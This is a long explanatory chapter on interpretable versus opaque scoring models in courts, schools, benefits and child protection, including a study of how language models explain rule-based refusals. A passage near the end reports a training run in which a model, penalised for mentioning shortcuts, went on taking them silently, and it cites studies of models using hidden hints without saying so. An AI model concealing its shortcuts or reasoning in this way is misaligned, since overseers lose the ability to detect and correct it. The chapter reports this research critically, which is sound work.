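Outsiders can try to imitate a secret model from the scores it produces. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, and fitted its own formula to them. The formula used race, and ProPublica took this as evidence that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can imitate a model that does not.

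ProPublica's better-known finding does not depend on that formula. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Anyone with the scores and arrest records can calculate these error rates without knowing how the model works, but the rates don't explain why a particular defendant's score was high.

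Courts and legislatures can remedy secrecy by ordering disclosure. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of software that had linked him to a DNA sample, on condition that they kept it confidential. A 2019 Idaho law makes the records behind pretrial risk tools public and bars companies from citing trade secrecy to withhold them from a defendant. When public school teachers challenged their scores in Texas, a federal court took secrecy more seriously than the Wisconsin court had.

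But disclosure does not make a complicated model understandable. A defence lawyer who received the millions of numbers inside a neural network would still need an expert and probably post-hoc explanations. A simple, published model avoids both the secrecy and the complexity.

### The case for using only interpretable models

Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings and build interpretable ones instead. She mainly claims that opaque models are often no more accurate. When the inputs are meaningful facts such as age and criminal record, she says, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. She also argues that people who can understand a model find mistakes in its data and improve the model. While predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms, but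 that interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

Her second argument is about faithfulness. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a defendant cannot know whether his case is one of them.

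This objection works well against explanations that try to imitate a whole model, as ProPublica's formula did, but less well against narrower statements. For example, "An income of 68 would bring approval" can be exactly true of a lender's neural network without reproducing the network, and the lender can check it by running the model once. Such a statement is faithful but leaves out a lot, and how much the omissions matter depends on what the person needs to do with the explanation.

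The third argument is that judges need to know what a score is based on to combine it properly with everything else. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A judge can also make the opposite mistake of counting the same facts twice. Loomis's judge may have done so when he cited Loomis's history and then said that COMPAS reinforced it, because the score was based largely on the same history. With a published formula, he could have seen the overlap.

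Finally, longer questionnaires are more likely to contain typing errors. If each item has a 1% chance of a mistake, about 73% of 130-item questionnaires would contain at least one, compared with about 3% of three-item questionnaires. If the risk score does use only six inputs, most mistakes on the long form would not affect it, but a defendant who cannot see the formula doesn't know which ones would.

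Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model, but says she has not come across such a task in her work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance. She thinks the main obstacle to transparent models is commercial, because a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a rule that fits on an index card.

### How CORELS finds a rule list

It is hard to prove that a good simple model exists. If an agency looks for one and fails, there may be none, or the agency may have searched badly. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed a method called CORELS to tell these apart. It searches for the best possible list of if-then rules and proves that it has found it. "Best" means the lowest value of

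$$R = \text{share of people misclassified} + \lambda K$$

where K is the number of rules and λ is a penalty for each one. With 1,000 people and a λ of 0.01, an extra rule has to prevent more than ten mistakes to be worth including.

There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds each list one rule at a time and abandons it once no further rules could make it the best. It can do this because the first rule that fits a person decides their prediction, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's mistakes.

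Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and misclassifies 335 of the 1,000 people. Its value is 0.335 + 0.03 = 0.365. The search then reaches an unfinished list whose first two rules already misclassify 350 people. Even if every remaining prediction were right, its value would be at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37. CORELS can therefore discard that list and every longer list that begins with it. It also skips rules that cover too few people to offset their penalty. When two unfinished lists contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the more accurate one.

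The search ends when CORELS has checked or ruled out every list. On data with thousands of people and hundreds of candidate rules, it usually found the best list in seconds and proved within about ten minutes that no other list was better. The proof covers only lists made from the conditions the researchers supplied, not other kinds of interpretable model, such as the additive models Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It also applies only to the training data, so the list may do worse on new people.

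On ProPublica's data from Broward County, CORELS produced this list for predicting a new arrest within two years:

| Order | Who the rule covers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men aged 18 to 20 | Yes |
| 2 | People aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Yes |
| 3 | Anyone with more than three prior offences | Yes |
| 4 | Everyone else | No |

Anyone can apply this list by hand. If Loomis's 12 arrests counted as prior offences, he would get a "yes", as he did from COMPAS, but he would know the reason. He would also know that correcting one or two arrests would not change the answer, because he would still have more than three. Nobody would need to argue about how the model used gender, because the first rule treats a 19-year-old man with a clean record as a likely reoffender and a 19-year-old woman with the same record as an unlikely one.

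### How accurate the simple models are

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on people it had not been trained on. Its rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) used the same source of data to test a formula based only on age and number of previous convictions. It was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. In an earlier study from 2014, cited by Justice Abrahamson, gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did.

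None of these models is very accurate. About 45% of the people in ProPublica's data had a new arrest recorded, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 55% of the time. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had included too many reoffenders by mistake and that the true rate was about 36%. On corrected data, predicting "no" for everyone would be right 64% of the time. The mistake affected COMPAS and the simple models alike, so the simple models may still be as accurate as COMPAS, but the published percentages make all of them look more useful than they are.

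The data also describe one county, mostly in 2013 and 2014. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022), which Rudin co-wrote, later tested models trained on records from Florida and Kentucky. Several interpretable models predicted as well as opaque ones and better than COMPAS. This supports the comparison, but the researchers concluded that each place needs its own up-to-date model, so a court cannot simply borrow the Broward County list.

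Dressel and Farid also found that people recruited online, given a short description of each defendant, predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS, but this result has held up less well. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) reproduced it under similar conditions, but found that algorithms beat people on three other data sets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each case whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, so these findings support giving them some kind of statistical help, but don't justify keeping it secret.

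### A right to a glass box

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) turn the technical argument into a legal one. Judges have often let companies and prosecutors keep models secret or use incomprehensible ones, partly because the judges assume that such models are more accurate. If interpretable models are just as accurate, the government gains little or nothing from using secret or incomprehensible ones that could outweigh the defendant's right to a fair hearing. Garrett and Rudin do not claim that courts should use AI, but they want courts to presume that any AI used against a defendant must be interpretable, and to make the government justify exceptions. They add that criminal records are full of errors, which lawyers can find only if they can see how a model uses the records.

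The argument depends on the evidence about accuracy. That evidence is good for predicting recidivism, where the inputs are a few facts about age and criminal record. It is weaker for facial recognition, because no short list of rules can identify a face from pixels. A presumption can include an exception for such cases, but the exception might cover some of the software that puts defendants at greatest risk of wrongful conviction.

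### What a readable rule does not fix

A simple model can still learn from biased data. COMPAS and CORELS are both tested on new arrests, not new crimes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people released into each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, and police arrest 60% of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second. The records will show 180 new arrests in the first and 90 in the second, and any model trained on them will rate people in the first as twice as likely to reoffend. People there will also have longer prior records for the same reason, so the rule about more than three prior offences will catch more of them. A lawyer could read and understand that rule without noticing the bias.

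In the Broward County results, using a simpler model did not remove racial gaps. Angelino and colleagues found that the differences in error rates between Black and white defendants were similar for CORELS and COMPAS. They also warn against using their rule lists to make policy, because the lists do not show what causes crime or account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

People can also understand a rule and reject it. Courts often treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people are less mature and more likely to change, but risk models give younger defendants higher scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) estimates that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. A judge who does not know this might show a 19-year-old leniency for his age and then cancel it by relying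 on his score. The first CORELS rule makes the conflict obvious, but the judge still has to decide whether being young and male should count against someone who has no record. Defendants can't do anything about their age, sex or past convictions, so the list offers them almost no recourse except getting older.

### What judges do with a readable score

A better model helps only if it improves decisions. Corrections officials in Wisconsin expected their staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a courtroom experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, a scorecard with published weights that uses nine factors about a person's age and record.

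The experiment covered 1,891 cases in which a judge had to choose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. The researchers gave the judge the scorecard in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The judge's decisions differed from the scorecard's recommendation in 30% of the cases without it and about 24% of the cases with it. The scorecard did not significantly improve how well the decisions separated people who would go on to miss court or commit a crime from those who would not.

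A judge may have good reason to depart from a score, such as knowing something it leaves out. In this experiment, following the scorecard every time would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. The study concerned bail in one county, so judges may respond differently at sentencing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that making a score readable will improve justice.

### The proposed federal evidence rule

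US courts have rules to keep unreliable expert testimony out of trials, but it is unclear whether these apply when a party presents a machine's output without an expert. For example, a police officer might run a facial recognition program and testify about the result without knowing how the program works. In 2025 federal judicial officials published proposed Rule 707, which would apply the expert standards to such "machine-generated" evidence. They held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

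In May 2026 the committee decided not to move forward with the rule for now. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no existing problem for the rule to solve. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published a narrower draft for further study. Under this draft, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof of reliability. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

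The draft's explanatory note lists "lack of interpretability" among the possible problems with AI evidence, but the rule would not require an interpretable model. It would therefore require much less than Garrett and Rudin ask for. It also would not have helped Loomis, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

Any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

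Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal for another way to challenge AI evidence. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the ban to AI output and use the existing exceptions to decide which outputs to admit. The committee, by contrast, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach would stop an officer from simply repeating a chatbot's opinion that the defendant was guilty, but a lawyer would still need access to the system to test any output the court admitted.

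### The EU's ban

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling them or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. Tools that predict reoffending without relying solely on profiling are generally legal, but the act classes them as high-risk.

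A tool like COMPAS could therefore be lawful in some uses, depending on what it takes into account besides the profile. The first CORELS rule would be harder to defend, because police who used it alone to pick out likely offenders would be predicting crime from age and sex. Publishing the rule would not make that legal.

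## Teachers, home care and benefits: government scores that people must be able to check

Eric Loomis could check the recorded answers behind his risk score but not the calculation. Teachers in Houston and disabled people in Arkansas had more success when they challenged government scores at about the same time. US states may not take "life, liberty, or property" from anyone without due process, and courts count some public jobs and benefits as property. Before a government body takes away such a job or benefit, it must usually give its reasons and allow the person a chance to show that it has made a mistake.

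### Houston's teacher scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, software owned by the company SAS. EVAAS is a value-added model, which tries to measure a teacher's effect on students by how much their test results improve. In outline, it compares the average improvement of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move it:

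$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{students' average growth}-\text{state average growth}}{\text{standard error}}$$

An index of 2 or more earned the top rating, "well above", and anything lower than −2 earned the bottom one, "well below".

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued in 2014, and nine teachers joined the case. SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, so even the district could not see them. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that teachers could not recalculate them. The union's expert could not reproduce the scores either, even though he had far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

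In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to throw out the due process claim. It relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. They had received a general description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but an appeals court held that this was not enough. Similarly, the school district gave Houston's teachers an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students whose results counted, but none of these let them verify a score.

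The district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but held that those secrets did not justify the district violating its employees' rights. The remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

### A right to check the sum

Under the ruling, teachers had a right to check the accuracy of their scores, but the ruling uses "accuracy" in a narrow sense. A score is accurate if SAS calculated it correctly by its own method, from the right data and with properly tested software. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measures good teaching. A government policy needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and the judge accepted that governments may use "blunt tools", so the teachers had no right to a better formula. He also rejected claims that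 the system was too vague and that it violated equal protection.

Even this limited right requires a lot of information. Suppose a teacher's 50 students improved by 1.98 points less than the state average, and the standard error is 1. Her index is −1.98, which is rated "below" average. If a clerk then enters one student's result wrongly, so that his improvement looks five points smaller, the class average falls by 0.1, the index falls to −2.08, and her rating drops to "well below". A list of important factors might put "your students' growth in mathematics" at the top in both cases, which would be faithful but give her no hint of the mistake. She needs the students' results to find the error and the formula to show that it changed her rating.

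The real calculation has many more layers, and each teacher's score depends on everyone else's. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and the rerun might change other teachers' reports. The judge was troubled that the district put cost before accuracy. He was more concerned that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the other scores.

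The district settled in October 2017. It agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports. The case therefore never went to trial, and one trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. But the standard still had a practical effect because, according to the American Federation of Teachers, the district had no contractor willing or able to meet it.

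### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for home help with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so that elderly and disabled residents can stay out of nursing homes. It is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, and almost half of the people in the programme lost some of their care, according to a federal appeals court in *Elder v. Gillespie* (Smith, 2022).

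A nurse still visited each person and worked through 286 questions, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The software then placed the person in a group with a fixed number of care hours, and the nurse could no longer adjust the hours. Seven people who sued had been getting 40 to 56 hours a week and lost 43% of those hours on average, which would cut 56 hours to about 32, although their health had not improved. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) says they had to sit in their own waste, go without meals and risk falls.

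The state had a reason for the change. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says that the federal Medicaid agency had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, the agency later told the state it could not return to nurses' discretion, which it called "subjective". A fixed rule can treat people with the same needs alike if it counts the right needs.

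Ethel Jacobs challenged the system in federal court. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (Marshall, 2016), the judge ruled that the state's notices were inadequate. He ordered the state to explain in plain terms why it was cutting someone's benefits, with specific references to the method and as much detail about the person's health as was reasonably practicable. But Jacobs lost her claim that the programme lacked "ascertainable standards". The judgment therefore gave people a right to a proper explanation, but not the ability to recalculate their scores, which the Houston judge had thought necessary.

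Lawyers found the faults in the algorithm only when they examined it for the litigation. Kevin De Liban, the clients' lawyer, said the calculations had not accounted for conditions such as cerebral palsy and diabetes. This is one side's account, and the rulings rest on other grounds. If it is right, a person with diabetes could have read all 286 recorded answers, found them all correct and still not have known why the hours were too few.

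The state courts instead objected to how the state had adopted the algorithm. In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven people. It found that they were likely to prove that the state had not properly announced the new method when it changed its rules, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage. In May 2018, another judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm until it had adopted rules for it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The state replaced it in January 2019 with a different assessment, which also uses an algorithm to process people's answers.

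Complaints about notices continued under the new system. In *Elder*, Jacquelyn Dearmore alleged that her notice did not tell her how to keep the 143 hours of care a month she had been receiving. The appeals court held that the right to adequate notice was already clearly established and let the case proceed. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000 and agreed to changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

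Idaho's experience was similar. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for people whose Medicaid support depended on the state's formula, told the US Senate that they had gained access to it only by suing. They found corrupt data, inputs the state had never validated, and results the formula's creators could not explain. A federal court ruled the system unconstitutional, but the case was still going on more than seven years later. Few people can bring a lawsuit to check a score. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* adds that someone who wins an individual appeal gets their benefits back, but the algorithm stays the same for everyone else.

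### What it takes to find a mistake

The information a person needs depends on where the mistake is. These examples use an invented home-care formula:

| Mistake | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | The nurse records that someone can eat without help | A copy of the recorded answers |
| In the calculation | The software ignores a diagnosis that the rule counts | The rule, and a way to rerun it on the recorded answers |
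| In the rule | The rule gives people with diabetes too few hours | The rule, and evidence about what they need |

The Houston judge's idea of accuracy covers mistakes in both the record and the calculation. If an agency publishes a simple scorecard or table of groups, people can find both kinds by hand. Finding them in a complicated model requires the code, the exact version the agency used and all the data that went into it. An agency that wants to protect a vendor's secrets could let an independent expert rerun the calculation in confidence. A New Jersey court ordered similar access to DNA software, but neither the Houston nor the Arkansas ruling settles whether such access would be enough.

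Feature attributions cannot replace any of this. SHAP divides whatever score the software produces among the inputs. If the software ignores a diagnosis by mistake, SHAP will correctly show that the diagnosis contributed nothing, and only someone who knows the rule would recognise the error.

### When a true reason is not enough

Many benefit decisions follow written rules that a program can apply exactly. Agencies can then ask a language model to explain the result in ordinary sentences. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested whether people could use such explanations to get a different decision.

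Federal rules bar a family from public housing if its net assets exceed $100,000 or if it owns a home that is suitable to live in. In one example, both rules applied to the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correctly explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation, but it didn't mention the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home.

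Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval, without changing what the person is asking for. A student who wants one kind of grant does not get recourse from advice to apply for another. In symbols, an explanation e is recourse-valid when

$$\exists\,y:\quad D(y)=\text{allow}\quad\text{and}\quad y_f=x_f\ \text{ for every fact } f\notin\Delta(e)$$

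Here x is the applicant's actual facts, y is an altered version of them, and D is the rule system. The set Δ(e) contains the facts that the explanation cites, except those that define the request. All facts outside this set must stay unchanged.

In this study, a reason is a minimal set of facts that is enough by itself for a refusal. The family has two reasons against it, {assets} and {home}. It has to remove both to get approval, so an explanation is sufficient only if it cites at least one fact from each. If the explanation cites only the assets, the family could fix those and still be refused because of {home}. When two reasons share a fact, changing that fact may remove both.

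In the invented lender's scorecard, by contrast, a higher income can make up for late payments, so "an income of 68 would bring approval" is good advice even though other inputs also lowered the score. Such advice can fail when any one of several rules can disqualify an applicant, because no amount of income makes up for a rule that bars homeowners.

### Seven rule systems and 20 models

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs. Three covered eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. The other four controlled access to documents, access to code, and which software could run on a computer cluster. Each set had few enough possible combinations of facts for a computer to check them all.

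In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had two or more reasons, citing only one of them failed to give recourse in 95 to 100% of cases. In the seventh system, which controlled access to code, the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, and citing any one of them was enough.

The study then drew 420 refusals from the seven systems, half with several reasons and half with one. (A few of the refusals with several reasons were left with one, or none, once the request itself was held fixed.) Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and the program worked out whether changing them could reverse the decision. This table gives the share of explanations that were recourse-valid when the models had to write two to four sentences for an audit log:

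| Number of reasons | Small open models | Open models with reasoning switched on | Leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Stronger models gave recourse much more often. Among refusals selected for having several reasons, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 99% of the time, compared with 23% for the weakest small model. Reasoning before answering also helped. But even the leading models failed on about one in six refusals with four or more reasons, where an applicant would have to change four or five facts on average to succeed.

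### Why checks of correctness miss the problem

One way to check an explanation is to ask whether it gives a reason that the rule system applied. For refusals with a single reason, this check identified explanations that gave recourse well, with an AUC of 0.93 for the small models. For refusals with several reasons, the AUC over all 20 models was 0.49, no better than guessing. The housing explanation passes the check because the asset limit did apply.

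Language models that marked the explanations missed the same problem. When Arunkumar V asked three of them whether the reasons were correct, they gave at least 84% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and those marks were a poor guide to recourse. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna gave marks that reached an AUC of 0.97, but a weaker model reached only 0.67. An agency would therefore have to test its marking model against the actual rules before relying on it.

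Asking the writing model to name every rule that caused the refusal also raised the share of recourse-valid explanations, by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had room to improve. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference for the three small models tested this way. Those models did best when the program computed the complete list of reasons and the models put it into words. Their explanations then gave recourse in 95% of cases on average.

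Access to the rules also matters, because if an agency shows a model only the application and the result, the model has to guess. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, gave recourse 97% of the time with the policy and 58% without it. On public housing, its rate fell from 100% to 15% without the policy.

Naming every reason makes the explanations longer, and it led the small models to cite more facts that had nothing to do with the refusal. In computer security, a full list can also help an attacker work out how to get in. People refused housing or food assistance have a stronger claim to the full list, because they lose time and benefits with each failed application and need to know every reason to contest the refusal. Even if the family proves that the agency overstated its assets, it will lose unless it knows that it must also answer the rule about the home.

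A credit denial letter that gives only the four suggested reasons can have the same problem, because an applicant who meets those four requirements can still fail a fifth.

### How far the housing results reach

The study counted every possible combination of facts once, so its percentages do not describe real caseloads. Applicants with four disqualifying facts may be far less common at a housing office than in the study. In that count, 2,204 of the 2,292 possible housing refusals had more than one reason. If most real refusals have only one reason, most short explanations will be good enough. The programs also simplify the law, for example by covering only people who live alone in the food-assistance rules.

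Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it never mentions that change. When Arunkumar V reran the decisions with exactly the changes that explanations proposed, far fewer succeeded. Across 13 models, 37 to 95% of the explanations addressed to the applicant were recourse-valid, but their advice worked as written in 8 to 56% of cases. No actual applicants took part in the study.

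With facts such as citizenship held fixed, 45% of the food-assistance refusals with several reasons, and 86% of those for public housing, could not be reversed by any other change. The useful explanation in these cases is that nothing the applicant can do will help, but the study did not measure whether models produce it.

### When the language model makes the decision

In all of these tests, a program applied the rules and the language model only described the result, so the program's reasons could be computed exactly and compared with the description. If an agency uses a language model to decide who gets emergency rent money, it has no separate rule to check the model's explanation against. The same model generates the explanation, so it may state that the applicant's income was too high when something else in the file changed the answer.

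Researchers have tested this by planting a hint in a question, such as a pattern that gives away the answer, and reading the reasoning the model writes before it replies. Arunkumar V's review cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models used such hints without mentioning them. It also cites 2026 work finding that most of the explanations models give do not contain enough to account for their answers. Models are also often wrong about what would have changed their decisions, though larger models make fewer such mistakes.

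Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Fewer mentions of shortcuts therefore did not mean that the model took fewer of them. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

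That result came from a training run, but it suggests a risk for benefits offices. If an agency finds that its model cites applicants' neighbourhoods and trains it to stop citing them, the neighbourhoods may disappear from the stated reasons but still affect the decisions.

A better test is to change a fact in the file and run the model again, several times if its outputs vary. This does not rely on the model's explanation of its own decision. However, changing one fact at a time fails when several reasons are each enough for a refusal. In the housing case, neither lowering the assets nor removing the home changes the refusal on its own, so the test would suggest that neither mattered. The tester has to change facts in combination, and a long application has very many combinations.

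Even thorough tests of this kind would not give a rejected applicant what the Houston judge asked for, because there is no agreed calculation to repeat. An agency can avoid this problem by having a program with published rules make the decision and using the language model only to explain the program's reasons in words. Language models can also help write the program. Arunkumar V cites a 2025 study of agencies using them to turn food-assistance and Medicaid policy into code. The study found the results accurate but incomplete. A caseworker or an applicant's lawyer can find a missing rule by comparing the code with the policy before anyone loses benefits because of it.

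## Building explanations with caseworkers, fraud analysts and lawyers

A caseworker who compares benefits software with the written policy can spot mistakes that its programmer would miss. This is the main reason for building explanations with domain experts. They know which inputs are meaningful, which mistakes do the most harm, what they can legally rely on and how long they have to decide. In the pneumonia project, for example, doctors knew enough to question the finding about asthma.

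Developers have often worked without this help. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found that only one of the studies it covered had consulted child-welfare workers about their needs. Child protection is still a good field for testing the idea, because researchers have since studied one tool that gave workers no reasons and another whose explanations workers helped design.

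### A score without reasons

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor then decides. Since 2016 both have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county was still using in May 2024. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the tool estimates how likely a judge is to order a child removed from home within two years. The tool covers only reports that state law lets the county dismiss without an investigation.

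According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the original version used county records to estimate the probability that each child would be removed from home and the probability of another call to the hotline about that child. The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the family. If three children scored 6, 9 and 18, the screener saw 18. A removal score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could override this.

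For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers saw only the score or a mandatory message, and one screener asked the interviewer how the tool worked. The county had published details of the model online but told its own staff little, because the designers feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

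The workers had tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored families. They guessed scores before running it, discussed surprising results, and ran cases with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their conclusions were right. For example, they recognized that earlier reports about a family raised its score. But they also thought that larger families always scored higher, although the model gave a negative weight to the number of children. One supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 even though the inputs seemed unchanged.

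Secrecy did not fully prevent manipulation either. One worker believed that the type of allegation affected the score, so they avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering data if this might raise the score unfairly.

A feature attribution would have helped with some of these problems. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of a father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. A list of the main factors would have confirmed that his records were the cause. One screener asked for such a list, with the top three things influencing the score.

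Other problems had little to do with a lack of explanations. An analytics team reviewed overrides at monthly meetings, and some workers said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement to avoid overriding too often. Many thought the tool predicted the wrong thing. They needed to know whether a child was safe now, not whether a judge would order the child's removal within two years. One pointed out that only the agency can remove children, so its own involvement makes the predicted outcome more likely. SHAP could accurately show how much each input contributed to the prediction, but this would not make the prediction more relevant to the screener's decision.

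CSDA's *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* gives a more favourable account, presenting the tool as a successful example of human-centred design. CSDA is a research centre at Auckland University of Technology, where one of the tool's developers works. The county did act on at least one request from workers, adding broad categories of allegation to the model in 2018. But workers told Kawakami and colleagues that when they questioned a score, they were usually told why it was right.

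### When the scores were wrong

A software fault let researchers study how the workers handled incorrect scores. After the tool's launch in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, including for a family's past contact with child welfare. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

Workers investigated 66% of all the cases the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They reacted more strongly to scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

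The 57% is not an error rate, because a family below the mandatory threshold may still need an investigation. The county investigated about 45% of cases overall. But the differences suggest that workers could often tell when a score was too low. They showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

The hotline workers did better than the clinicians in the Michigan experiment, who were misled by biased models even with heatmaps. The workers had information that the model lacked, because they had heard the call and could open the original records to find the history that the tool had counted as zero. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so people trained with it might not do as well.

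De-Arteaga and colleagues think explanations could have helped or harmed here. A line such as "no past referrals" might have exposed the fault to anyone who knew the family's history. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The study used past decisions, so it cannot show which would have happened.

Workers also corrected for patterns they considered unfair. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the Allegheny workers reduced the tool's racial disparities, whether or not they meant to. One worker saw no reason to count a prison term from ten years earlier against a family.

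### Designing Sibyl with screeners

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score. Teams there decide most cases together and spend five to ten minutes on each. The researchers first watched them work without the score. The teams spent much of the discussion listing "risk factors" and "protective factors" and weighing them against each other. When they later tried the score without explanations, they tended to ignore it if it contradicted their own judgment.

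The researchers then designed five kinds of explanation and asked the screeners about them. They dropped one and tested the other four with 13 screeners, who worked through 73 case reviews in total and marked which explanations had helped.

| Explanation | What it shows | Reviews in which it helped | Screeners' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor list | How much each factor raised or lowered this score, from SHAP | 91.8% | Close to how they already discuss cases |
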